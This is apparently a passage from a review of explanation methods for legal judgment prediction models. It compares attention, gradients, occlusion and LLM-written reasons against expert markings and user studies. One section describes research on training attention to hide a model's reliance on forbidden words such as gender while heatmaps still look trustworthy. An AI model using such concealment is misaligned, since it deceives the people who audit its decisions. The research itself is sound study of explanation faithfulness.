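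The table shows how well the paragraphs that integrated gradients ranked highest matched the expert markings at each stage. The standard errors are about 3 points.

| Prediction task | Random | Original model | Without paragraph numbers | With adversarial training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation (2019 data, test cases) | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Articles alleged | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
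| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, allegations given | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

Agreement rose at every stage. The gain from adversarial training was statistically significant on the first three tasks (p between 0.008 and 0.031), but not on the last (p = 0.071) or on a separate set of 25 validation cases from the 2019 data. Prediction scores stayed within 1.7 points of the original model's on every measure, so the models could predict about as well without relying so heavily on the listed details.

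The expert also rated highlights from 40 cases on a scale from −2 to 2, without knowing which model had produced them. Adversarial training raised the average rating for highlighting enough text from 0.15 to 0.55, and the rating for avoiding irrelevant text from 0.48 to 0.63.

For the 2019 data, the same expert chose the irrelevant words and marked the passages, which may have favoured the adversarial model. A different expert marked the cases for the other three tasks, so the gains on those tasks are more convincing.

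The word lists are also debatable. The expert judged each word on its own and classed "arrested" and "detained" as irrelevant for predicting violated articles, although both matter in complaints about the right to liberty. "Religious" was on another list because the legally relevant word would be "freedom". Discouraging the model from using such words may remove real evidence along with the shortcuts. A stronger network might also find details in the document vector that a discriminator misses.

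### Correlations with the court's own references

In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (2024), Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh found almost no agreement between explanations and silver rationales. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT to classify each article as violated, alleged but not violated, or not alleged. They then scored each paragraph with integrated gradients and with contrastive explanations. The contrastive method masks a paragraph and measures only the part of the resulting change that separates two answers, such as "violated" and "not violated".

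The correlations between these scores and the silver rationales ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, and the highest was not statistically significant. Random scores reached 0.045. The largest significant correlation, 0.088, came from contrastive explanations of violations. When the researchers repeated the test with Longformer, a model for longer texts, the corresponding correlation was −0.060, and this change of sign suggests that the relationship is probably not real.

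Ties in the markings keep Kendall's τ below 1 even for a perfect ranking, but they cannot explain values this low. If a court cites 8 of 25 paragraphs, the highest possible τ is 0.67.

The weak result is partly due to the silver rationales. They cover the whole case, so a paragraph that the court cited for Article 3 also counts as correct in an explanation of the model's answer on Article 10. Most answers in this study concern articles that nobody alleged were violated, and the court's references are a poor standard for judging explanations of those answers.

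Relevant paragraphs can still make a confusing explanation. In one custody dispute, the model correctly predicted that the court would find no violation of the right to a fair trial. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph supports this prediction, as it describes how a national court dismissed the father's request because he had not submitted the required documents. The second-ranked paragraph describes the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as support for the opposite outcome.

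They also tested whether the model used legal concepts, such as the presumption of innocence. Their method, concept erasure, changes the model's vectors so that a simple classifier can no longer detect a concept in them. If the model relied on the concept, its predictions should then get worse. The researchers found no significant effect and concluded that such models "do not appear to be grounded in legal reasoning".

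This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. For 11 of the 20 concepts related to fair trials, the classifier scored an F1 of 0 on the test cases even before the erasure, so there may have been little to erase. The largest reported fall in F1 was 0.26, from 0.39 to 0.13, for articles alleged but not violated. That would be a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two figures probably come from different sets of cases, because the paper gives only one baseline for two collections.

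Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite *Why Do Tenants Sue Their Landlords?* (Salaün, Gotti and colleagues, 2022) as evidence of low agreement between integrated gradients and experts. That study sorts the vocabulary of Quebec housing cases into topics and does not use integrated gradients, so it is not evidence on this question.

### Occlusion on Indian judgments

Malik and colleagues chose occlusion for the Indian judgments after finding that LIME could not handle such long documents and that integrated gradients and attention-based methods highlighted only a few words or short phrases.

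Their model divides a judgment into chunks of 512 tokens, and a recurrent network combines the chunk vectors. To score chunk c, they mask its vector and compute

s_c = p − p_c

where p is the probability of the predicted decision with all chunks and p_c is the probability without chunk c. They keep the chunks with positive scores, since these supported the decision. Within each one, they mask one sentence at a time, measure the change in the output and divide it by the sentence's length. The explanation consists of the top 40% of sentences in each of these chunks.

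This procedure captures only part of how the full model works. Neighbouring chunks share 100 tokens, so masking one chunk leaves some of its text in the input. The sentence scores come from the language model's own output layer, so they do not account for the recurrent network that makes the final prediction.

The Jaccard similarity with the five experts ranged from 0.317 to 0.333, and ROUGE-L from 0.407 to 0.444. Malik and colleagues concluded that the model's explanations differed widely from the experts'. They did not report scores for randomly chosen sentences, so it is unclear how much better than chance these results are.

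In the same study, attention and occlusion both gave their highest scores, averaged over the test set, to the chunks at the end of the judgment. Models that could process only 512 tokens also predicted best from the last 512. The best of them, RoBERTa, had an F1 of 71.8, compared with 75.4 for a hierarchical version with attention that covered the whole judgment. The end of the judgment therefore probably influences these models' predictions most, although Malik and colleagues measured attention and occlusion on two slightly different models. These results do not show whether attention weights are accurate for individual sentences.

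### Occlusion on Swiss cases

For the Swiss cases, Santosh and colleagues removed between one and four sentences with the same expert label and measured the change in the model's confidence. They counted the removed text as supporting the prediction if confidence fell and as opposing it if confidence rose. They then compared these results with the experts' labels in about 28,000 altered texts from 74 cases.

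They tested six model designs. Some used a separate language model for each of German, French and Italian, while others used one multilingual model, and half were also trained on machine-translated cases. The table compares prediction with explanation. The fourth row gives the score of a rule that labels every removed passage as supporting, calculated from the number of passages with each label.

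| | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction F1, lowest to highest | 67.9–70.6 | 69.2–71.8 | 65.3–71.2 |
| F1 for supporting passages, lowest to highest | 15.1–27.0 | 40.2–48.5 | 11.2–19.7 |
| Rank correlation between the two scores | 0.09 | −0.37 | 0.94 |
| F1 if every passage counts as supporting | 18 | 56 | 4 |

Models that predicted better also explained better in Italian, but not in German or French. The French model with the highest prediction score had the lowest score for supporting passages. With only six models per language, these correlations are rough, but they support Santosh and colleagues' conclusion that accurate prediction does not guarantee good explanations.

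The French models' explanations scored highest, mainly because 39% of the French test passages are labeled as supporting, compared with 10% of the German and 2% of the Italian ones. All six French models still scored below a rule that labels every passage as supporting.

The method also handles neutral passages badly. Because it classifies a passage by the sign of the change in confidence, even a tiny change makes a neutral passage count as supporting or opposing. The F1 for neutral passages was never above 19.1, although they make up most of the German and Italian test set. Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure would account for the size of the change.

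They found a shortcut in the Swiss models too. When they replaced the name of the lower court with another court's name, up to 4.9% of predictions in a language flipped from approval to dismissal, and up to 4.8% flipped the other way. These names average seven words in texts of about 350 words.

### How much of the disagreement lies in the models?

The tests with paragraph numbers, the word "represented" and court names are the strongest evidence against the models, because they measure changes in the predictions directly, without an explanation method. They show that the models sometimes use text no lawyer would mark as important, so a faithful explanation of such a prediction must differ from what the experts marked.

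Adversarial training raised agreement with experts on violated articles from 40.1 to 46.0. The explanation method and the expert markings stayed the same, so the improvement probably came from the model. It closed about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score, which gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement comes from the models. Their full share is probably larger, since the researchers could only target distractions they had found.

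The causes of the rest of the gap are harder to separate. On the same 50 cases and nearly the same task, predicting the alleged articles, hard attention reached 53.6, while integrated gradients reached 44.8 even after adversarial training. Hard attention may have led its model to use better evidence, or the other model may have already used that evidence and integrated gradients failed to identify it. Applying integrated gradients to the hard-attention model would help settle this, but neither study did so. Some of the gap is also due to the markings, because a second lawyer would not have chosen exactly the same paragraphs.

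Comparisons between datasets are much less informative, because the studies differ in what they score and in what counts as chance.

| Study | Unit | Measure | Score | Chance or simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalkidis and colleagues, ECtHR | Paragraph | Mean R-precision | 53.6 | 35.1 |
| Santosh and colleagues, ECtHR | Paragraph | Mean R-precision | 46.0 | 36.7 |
| Staliūnaitė and colleagues, ECtHR | Paragraph | Rank correlation | 0.003–0.094 | Up to 0.045 |
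| Malik and colleagues, India | Sentence | Jaccard similarity | 0.32–0.33 | Not reported |
| Santosh and colleagues, Switzerland | One to four sentences | F1 for supporting passages | 11–49 | 4–56 |
| Paul and Goyal, India | Chunk | KL divergence (lower is better) | 41.6–50.9 | Not reported |

Even the two Indian studies cannot be ranked against each other. They use the same 56 judgments and the same five experts, but one scores a selection of sentences and the other scores a whole distribution of weights. To find out whether attention or occlusion matches the Indian experts better, researchers would have to apply both to the same model and score them with the same measure. They would also have to score two baselines, random sentences and a rule that always picks the end of the judgment.

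## Can attention agree with experts and still misreport what the model used?

A score for agreement with experts does not measure how the model reached its prediction, so attention can match the experts' markings perfectly and still misrepresent what the model used. To detect this, researchers have to change something in the input or the model and measure the effect. Even then, different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attention weights.

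### Four combinations of plausible and faithful

Suppose a model predicts that the ECtHR found a violation in a case where police officers beat the applicant, and an expert marks only the paragraph about the beating. The model may have used that paragraph or the paragraph number at the start of the facts, which was a shortcut in the 2019 ECtHR data.

| The heatmap highlights | The model used | Plausible | Faithful | Agreement with the expert |
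|---|---|---|---|---|
| The beating | The beating | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The beating | The paragraph number | Yes | No | 1 |
| The paragraph number | The paragraph number | No | Yes | 0 |
| The applicant's year of birth | The beating | No | No | 0 |

Any heatmap that highlights the beating gets a perfect score, even if the model used something else to make its prediction, and a score of 0 is just as hard to interpret.

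If a model relies on the paragraph number, a heatmap that highlights the number shows the developer a fault in the model. A developer who chose explanation methods by their agreement with experts would discard the method that produced this heatmap and keep one that doesn't show the fault.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and remove-and-retrain

Two common tests of faithfulness measure how the model's confidence changes when part of the text is missing:

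sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R)

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R)

Here x is the full text, R is the highlighted text, ŷ is the label the model predicted from the full text, and p is its confidence in that label. Both measures can be calculated without expert markings. If an explanation is faithful, sufficiency should be small, because the model stays about as confident when it sees only the highlighted text, and comprehensiveness should be large, because its confidence drops when that text is removed.

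Both tests need a cut-off to decide which tokens count as highlighted. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes "soft" versions that avoid the cut-off by altering tokens according to their attention weights.

Namazov and colleagues use normalized versions, which compare the result with a blank text, ∅, in which every word is masked. Apart from a rule for cases where confidence rises, their formulas reduce to

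NormSuff = (p(ŷ | R) − p(ŷ | ∅)) / (p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | ∅))

NormComp = (p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R)) / (p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | ∅))

The denominator is the model's confidence with the full text minus its confidence with a blank text. NormSuff is the share of this difference that the highlighted text restores on its own, and NormComp is the share lost when the highlighted text is removed. Higher is better for both.

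Suppose the model in the invented case used the paragraph number. Its confidence is 0.90 with the full text and 0.50 with blank text.

| Highlighted text | Confidence with only this text | Confidence without it | NormSuff | NormComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The beating | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The paragraph number | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The heatmap that a lawyer would reject does much better on both tests.

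Like other removal tests, these two can mislead because the model never saw texts with gaps in training. Remove-and-retrain tries to avoid this problem:

1. Score every token in the training, validation and test texts with the explanation method.
2. Mask the k% of tokens with the highest scores.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts.
4. Calculate the drop, F1(0) − F1(k), where F1(0) is the score with nothing masked.

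If a method finds the important tokens, F1 should fall sharply even when k is small. The test removes the same share of tokens for every method, so none benefits from highlighting more text.

However, the new model may learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. For example, Santosh and colleagues' original model relied heavily on the paragraph numbers in the 2019 data, but a new model trained without them predicted just as well. Remove-and-retrain would therefore rate a heatmap that highlights those numbers as worthless, even though it would correctly show what the original model used.

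### Testing explanations on corrected ECtHR data

Namazov and colleagues ran all these tests on one legal model, after building a cleaner dataset. They found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations in the 2019 ECtHR data were actually non-violations. Most of the rest were inadmissible. In others the court had found a violation, but its conclusion lacked the keywords the original researchers searched for. The 2021 ECtHR dataset had far fewer errors, with 726 real non-violations out of 762.

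For the new dataset, they collected about 390,000 entries from the court's database, HUDOC, and kept the 89,000 that were in English and had intact metadata. A legal expert helped them choose filters, such as treating a conclusion that awards the applicant money as implying a violation even if it doesn't use the word. They left out inadmissible cases, cases the court had struck out, and cases in which it found the same article both violated and not violated. This left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The experiments used all the non-violation cases and an equal number of violation cases.

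The model, a hierarchical LEGAL-BERT, had an F1 score of 0.77 overall, 0.76 on Article 6 cases and 0.83 on Article 8 cases.

Namazov and colleagues compared seven ways of scoring tokens: random scores, attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, integrated gradients, input multiplied by gradient, LIME, and DeepLift, which compares the network's internal activity on the real text with its activity on a blank baseline. They describe the attention scores only as normalized, so it is unclear which of the model's heads and layers the scores came from.

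They also tested two techniques for extracting passages:

- **MaRC** (Masked Rationale Creation) learns a separate mask for each case. It looks for text that supports the prediction by itself and leaves little support behind. It also favours short selections made of neighbouring tokens.
- **ISR** (instance-specific rationale extraction) tries all seven scoring methods with passages of different lengths. For each case, it keeps the combination whose removal changes the model's output most.

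The table compares most of these methods. The last two columns give the model's F1 when it is given only the highlighted text and when that text is removed. A lower score is better in the last column.

| Method | NormSuff | NormComp | F1, highlighted text only | F1, highlighted text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
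| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

Raw attention did no better than random choice when measured by the model's confidence, but when measured by F1, it was the best of the nine methods at finding passages that were enough for the model to make its prediction. The model's F1 was 0.73 with only those passages, close to its 0.77 on full texts. DeepLift came second with 0.68. Attention also did best under remove-and-retrain.

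### Why the tests conflict

One reason is that F1 ignores confidence. If the model's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55 when only the highlighted text remains, its answer stays the same and so does F1. But if its confidence on a blank text is 0.50, NormSuff is only 0.11. The passages that attention selects may therefore preserve most of the model's answers while losing most of its confidence. F1 also compares the answers with the court's rulings, not with the model's original predictions, so a selection gets credit for correcting one of the model's mistakes even though that isn't a sign of faithfulness.

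MaRC and ISR also have a built-in advantage on some of the tests. MaRC optimises its mask for nearly the same quantities that NormSuff and NormComp measure. ISR chooses passages by the effect of removing them, which should raise NormComp but not necessarily NormSuff, and its scores fit that pattern. Both did only moderately well under remove-and-retrain. Namazov and colleagues suggest that this is because they select whole stretches of text, whereas remove-and-retrain masks individual tokens.

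The NormComp of 0.45 for random passages suggests that damaging the text causes much of the loss of confidence. Normalization can also add noise. If confidence is 0.62 with the full text and 0.60 with a blank one, a 0.01 change in confidence moves either score by 0.5.

This study's version of remove-and-retrain may have favoured attention. Namazov and colleagues masked tokens with high positive scores first. For methods that also give negative scores, tokens with strong negative scores therefore stayed in the text, where the new model could learn from them. Attention has no negative scores, so the tokens it weighted most heavily were always masked first.

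Sufficiency also depends on the text around the highlights. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.80 when it reads only the highlighted passage. If adding the rest of the case raises this to 0.95, sufficiency is 0.15, and if it lowers it to 0.60, sufficiency is −0.20. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, propose calling the measure "contextual impact" for this reason.

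They tested four small language models on short texts in which people had marked the important words. They expected models to predict better when the marked words alone were nearly sufficient, but often found the opposite. This is partly arithmetic, because they measured confidence in the correct label. That confidence can fall a long way when the other words are removed only if it starts high, which usually means the original prediction was right. Their broader point about context still holds and matters for court cases, where the facts on one side can weaken those on the other.

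### The legal expert's verdict

A legal expert then judged passages from ten cases, without the surrounding text. In nine cases, the ISR passages neither supported the finding of a violation nor were enough to infer one. The same was true of the MaRC passages in seven cases. In an earlier round with five other cases, a majority of experts found that only 13 of 159 MaRC passages and 8 of 170 ISR passages supported the outcome.

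The main problem was that many passages made no sense. ISR selected 25 fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a Moscow flat, including "000 . 8 . on 28" and "family . 12 . on 15". Fourteen of them contain what looks like a paragraph number. The model may have used the numbering as a shortcut, as models did with the 2019 data, or the scoring methods may simply tend to give numbers and punctuation high scores. The expert's verdict doesn't show which explanation is right, since the fragments are implausible either way.

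Another expert selected passages by hand, choosing whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them. These selections made more sense even though they were shorter overall, with 3,959 tokens across the ten cases compared with 5,183 for MaRC.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, despite strong faithfulness scores. Those scores come mainly from MaRC, which optimises for them. The expert did not judge raw attention by itself, so the study doesn't show whether this model's attention weights are plausible. A heatmap would also have shown the surrounding sentences, which might have made the same fragments easier to understand. With only ten cases and one expert, the difference between nine failures and seven is too small to rank ISR and MaRC.

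The researchers also tried to replace the expert with three open-weight language models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2. The highest agreement with the expert was a kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). Newer models may do better.

### Attention trained to match people

In attention supervision, developers train attention to match experts more closely by penalizing the distance between the weights and human markings. Agreement is then even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because developers trained the model to produce it.

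Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this with an LSTM that predicts how one person or thing in a sentence feels about or affects another. They used KL divergence as the penalty, with the human markings as the first distribution. Prediction scores rose by about five to eight points on their two datasets.

Crowd workers compared the supervised heatmaps with ordinary ones on MPQA, a set of news texts. They preferred the supervised heatmap in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

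To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one that affected the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, to reach it. With supervised attention, the average on MPQA was 17 words. The words ranked above the most influential one held 69% of the attention, compared with an expected 50% for a random order. People preferred the heatmaps from supervised attention, but the heatmaps were a poor guide to what the model used.

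On GFBF, a set of sentences about whether one thing helps or harms another, supervision made attention both more plausible and more faithful. When the model's prediction was correct, supervision cut the number of words a reader had to check from 8.5 to 2.0. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the results differed from those on MPQA because of the markings, which average fewer than two words on GFBF but more than four on MPQA, including words the model may not need. Legal markings are much longer. In the ECtHR study with two experts, each marked several hundred words per allegation, so legal data probably resembles MPQA more than GFBF.

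*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports a similar split for BERT. Supervising one attention head raised overlap with human markings from 0.130 to 0.539. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, but comprehensiveness worsened slightly, from 0.447 to 0.417. The paper calls the new explanations more faithful, although only one of the two faithfulness tests improved. Supervision worked about equally well on any head in layers 6 to 11, which may mean that a single head can learn to copy the markings while the rest of the model changes little.

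*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025), first presented in 2021 and posted in 2025, examines only plausibility. It compares ordinary attention with words that people had highlighted to explain whether one sentence follows from another. Attention often fell on punctuation and words such as "the". A simple rule that favours words with similar meanings in the two sentences matched the human highlights better. The dataset is known to contain shortcuts, and Nguyen et al. point out that faithful attention would look implausible if the model used them.

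In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of making an LSTM's attention more plausible. They penalized attention that spread over many words, trained it on human markings, or trained it on a rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives. All three improved plausibility to some extent, though the rule helped little on hate speech. When the penalty was too strong, attention ended up on a single word, such as "with".

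On restaurant reviews, training on the rule made attention more plausible than training on human markings did. The plausibility score rose to about 0.65, the same as the rule's own score, so applying the rule directly to a review would produce an equally plausible heatmap without any model. The researchers did not measure faithfulness. They found that adding LSTM layers made attention less plausible whichever method they used, and they doubt that attention in deep transformers can be plausible.

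### Attention trained to hide what the model uses

Developers can also use such a penalty to hide evidence. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention away from a list of forbidden words by adding this term to the loss:

−λ log(1 − Σᵢ αᵢmᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the attention weight of word i, mᵢ is 1 if word i is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 if forbidden words receive half the attention and almost 0 if they receive 0.1%.

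If the forbidden words are all those an expert left unmarked, the expression in brackets is the total attention on the marked words, so minimising the penalty trains attention to agree with the expert. A developer can use the same formula to make highlights clearer or to conceal a bias.

In one experiment, Pruthi and colleagues had models predict from short biographies whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so that gender helped with the prediction. An LSTM with pooling attention was right 96.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% when the words that reveal gender were removed. Penalizing attention to those words cut their share of attention from 50.3% to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. BERT gave similar results, even when the penalty applied to whichever head gave those words the most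 attention.

Three graduate students then looked at 50 heatmaps from each version of the LSTM. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with the altered attention. They rated the altered heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. The altered heatmaps looked convincing because they still highlighted relevant words such as "medicine".

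The models used different ways to keep relying on the forbidden words despite the penalty. An LSTM can pass information from a forbidden word to its neighbours before the attention step. In a task where the model had to identify a person's gender, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the gender words to zero after training, and the LSTM was still right more than 99% of the time. A simpler model could not pass information between words, so it learned much longer vectors for the forbidden words, which it could then use even with tiny attention weights. When the researchers set those weights to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

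The same could be done with legal models. A developer could train a model to put little attention on the names of lower courts, which influence some predictions in the Swiss models. The hierarchical models for Indian appeals have an LSTM before their pooling attention, so information about a court could still reach the output through neighbouring chunks while the heatmap highlighted only the facts and the law.

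### Can supervision change what the model uses?

Supporters of attention supervision reply that it can improve the model itself, not just the heatmap. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used people's written explanations to supervise attention. Their models improved on the dataset they were trained on and on others, and the researchers attribute this to the models learning features that generalise better. The GFBF results also support this reply, because the most influential word moved much closer to the top of the attention ranking.

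However, better predictions do not prove that the model relies more on the marked words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a transformer on film reviews with supervised attention, then explained its predictions with other methods that the training had not supervised. If the model relied more on the marked words, those explanations should also match the markings better.

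The table shows how well each method ranked the marked words above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one 50. ALTI and DecompX trace each word's contribution through the model's layers. For the last column, the researchers trained the model under a requirement that rollout, which combines attention from all layers, closely match the markings.

| Explanation method | No supervision | Top-layer attention supervised | Rollout supervised, close match required |
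|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Supervising top-layer attention more than doubled the score for top-layer attention but barely changed most of the other scores. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the penalty in the top layer and kept using other words in the layers below. Its predictions on reviews from other sources still improved slightly, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. A model can therefore do better on new datasets without relying more on the marked words.

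Supervising rollout with the stricter requirement raised every score, so it probably changed what the model used. It also made the predictions worse, lowering F1 from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original kind of review and from 83.9 to 81.4 on Amazon reviews. Kamp and colleagues found that supervising last-layer attention improved BERT's average score on only 6 of 14 tasks, though it helped considerably when BERT had to recognise arguments about unfamiliar topics.

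The test by Ferreira and colleagues relies on other explanation methods, which can be wrong too. A legal version could also change the input directly. Researchers would fine-tune the same model several times with attention supervision and several times without. They would then remove the passages that experts had marked, separately replace the names of lower courts, and count how many predictions each change altered. If supervision had changed what the model used, removing the marked passages should alter more predictions in the supervised models than in the others, and replacing court names should alter fewer. If it had changed only the heatmap, both counts should be about the same in the two groups.

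## Are attention highlights useful to lawyers, and do reasons written by language models serve them better?

Attention highlights can be useful without explaining a prediction, for example by leading a reader to the right page of a long document. In the few legal studies that tested them with users, highlights did not measurably help people decide cases, but two legal editors checked summaries faster with them. Many legal AI systems now use large language models, which write reasons in sentences. Experts often rate these reasons favorably, but the ratings do not show that the reasons led to the prediction.

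### Highlights for deciding a case

In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) tested highlights from a model that predicts decisions in domain name disputes at the World Intellectual Property Organization. To win, a trademark owner must show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the domain name's holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith.

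Researchers trained an attention network that could predict decisions, and highlighted the text it weighted heavily. In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably make decisions faster or more accurate, though the test could have missed a small benefit.

In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, Branting (2020) called the attempt ineffective for decision support. Branting argues that an explanation helps people with a legal task only if it uses legally meaningful concepts or facts of the case. A highlight on a registration date points to a fact, but it does not show which of the three requirements the date supports or whether it helps the trademark owner.

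In the alternative that Branting describes, separate models first predict 46 factual features from the text, such as whether the domain name contains the whole trademark. Another model then predicts the decision from those features. A user can check each feature against the file and see which requirement it belongs to, although the step from text to feature is still opaque. Branting reports no user test of these explanations and notes that researchers have only anecdotal evidence of what people without a lawyer need.

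### Highlights for checking a summary

*Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) found a clearer benefit in a different task, in which legally trained editors review machine-written summaries of the allegations in new court cases. The cases are 10 to 100 pages long. For each word of a summary, the model computes attention weights over the words of the case. The researchers averaged these weights over the whole summary and displayed them in shades of blue.

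They also tested "source highlights", which come from a program separate from the model. The program finds the sentences in the case that share the most word pairs with the summary and colours them in a single shade.

Two experienced editors reviewed cases in two rounds, three weeks apart. In each round, each editor reviewed 11 cases with highlights and 11 without. Both editors had the same cases, but with the conditions swapped. The table gives the median seconds per case.

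| Round and condition | Editor 1 | Editor 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, attention highlights | 73.3 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| First round, no highlights | 131.7 | 170.7 | 148.0 |
| Second round, source highlights | 117.0 | 129.5 | 117.9 |
| Second round, no highlights | 72.2 | 128.0 | 119.5 |

With attention highlights, the median time saving per case was 37%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0018). Source highlights saved almost no time. But Editor 1 was as fast without highlights in the second round as with attention highlights in the first, so differences between batches of cases, or between days, can be as large as the measured benefit. Norkute and colleagues call the study a rapid pilot, and they did not measure whether the summaries were as accurate after the faster reviews.

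Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues used the same kind of summaries and highlights in a larger, randomised study, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (2023). They asked 206 students from nine US law schools to answer questions about three legal complaints. Every student saw a machine-written summary of each complaint, but only one group saw highlights. Software recorded once a second which lines were on the screen.

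Both groups divided their time across the complaints in nearly the same way, and reading time did not closely follow the attention weights in either group. On one complaint, students with highlights read at a more even pace. The test for this appears to count thousands of screen readings from the same students as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Nielsen and colleagues find it reassuring that highlights did not change where students spent their time, since lawyers should not let a machine decide what they read. Their study does not contradict the editors' time savings, because it compared how students divided their reading time, not how long they read in total. The tasks were also different. The students answered questions about a complaint, while the editors checked and corrected a summary.

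### Why a highlight can save time without explaining a prediction

An editor who checks a summary of a complaint must find where the complaint makes each allegation. Suppose the summary says that an employer dismissed the plaintiff for reporting a safety fault, and a highlight leads the editor to paragraph 12, which says the same. The editor can approve the sentence at once, even if the model took the allegation from paragraph 40, because paragraph 12 is enough to confirm that the complaint makes it.

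A user can't confirm a predicted decision by checking the highlighted text. If a model predicts that a trademark owner will win and highlights the date the holder registered the domain name, the user can verify the date. To verify the prediction, the user still has to apply the three requirements to the facts, which is most of the work.

Attention also has a more direct role in this summarising model, a pointer-generator network, than in a classifier. The network can copy words from the source text, and its attention weights set the probability of copying each word. Norkute and colleagues suggest that attention highlights worked better than source highlights partly because they were closer to the model's own decision-making. But attention highlights also covered more text, and the study can't separate this simpler cause from the first. The editors used the paler passages to find details to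 add. In one case, the highlighted text helped an editor notice and correct a summary that described an insurance dispute as a car accident case.

The highlights also gave the editors too much confidence. They had the impression that the system had examined the whole case, and one editor took the lack of highlighted injuries as a sign that there were none to report. But the attention weights covered only the first 4,800 tokens of each case, and the researchers set the rest to zero, so an injury described late in a long complaint would not have been highlighted.

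### Attention and prompting for the same task

Developers can also prompt a large language model to give an answer and write out its reasons. Pawar and colleagues compared this with their attention model for statute prediction, which presents up to three sentences from the case as its explanation. They gave the language model the text of one provision and a shortened version of the case, and told it to answer whether the provision applies and explain why in at most two sentences. In the version shown here, they first told it to list what the case and the provision have in common.

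The table gives the micro-averaged F1 for prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Indian Penal Code (1,000 cases) | European Convention (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 0.470 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.405 | 0.615 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.358 | 0.620 |

The attention model predicted better, but it had learned from thousands of labelled cases, while the language models had no training for the task. They received at most 25 sentences per case and could choose only among the three or five provisions the attention model had ranked highest. Both language models are also weak by current standards.

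Pawar and colleagues then rated the written explanations from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (satisfactory and specific to the case). The average score for each model and dataset ranged from 1.71 to 1.95. The raters were co-authors of the paper, not independent lawyers. Two people rated each explanation and gave the same score 83.7% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.31, partly because nearly all the scores were 2.

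They rated explanations only for correct answers, so the ratings don't show whether written reasons help users spot wrong answers, which is what users most need explanations for. Nobody rated the sentences that the attention model selected or ran the removal tests on the language models, so the study does not establish which method explains its predictions better.

Some of the low-rated explanations contain false statements, a risk that highlights avoid. In a case about premium bonds, a language model's answer that Article 6 of the Convention did not apply was correct, but its explanation wrongly limited the article to criminal matters. Article 6 also covers civil rights. In an Indian case, the model's explanation mistakenly listed four of the victim's relatives among the attackers. A highlighted sentence can be irrelevant, but it always comes from the case file. For a complaint of discrimination,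 the attention model selected the sentence in which the applicant alleged that officers had repeatedly referred to his Roma origin. A lawyer can see at once why that sentence matters and doesn't need to check whether the model invented it.

### How experts rate written reasons

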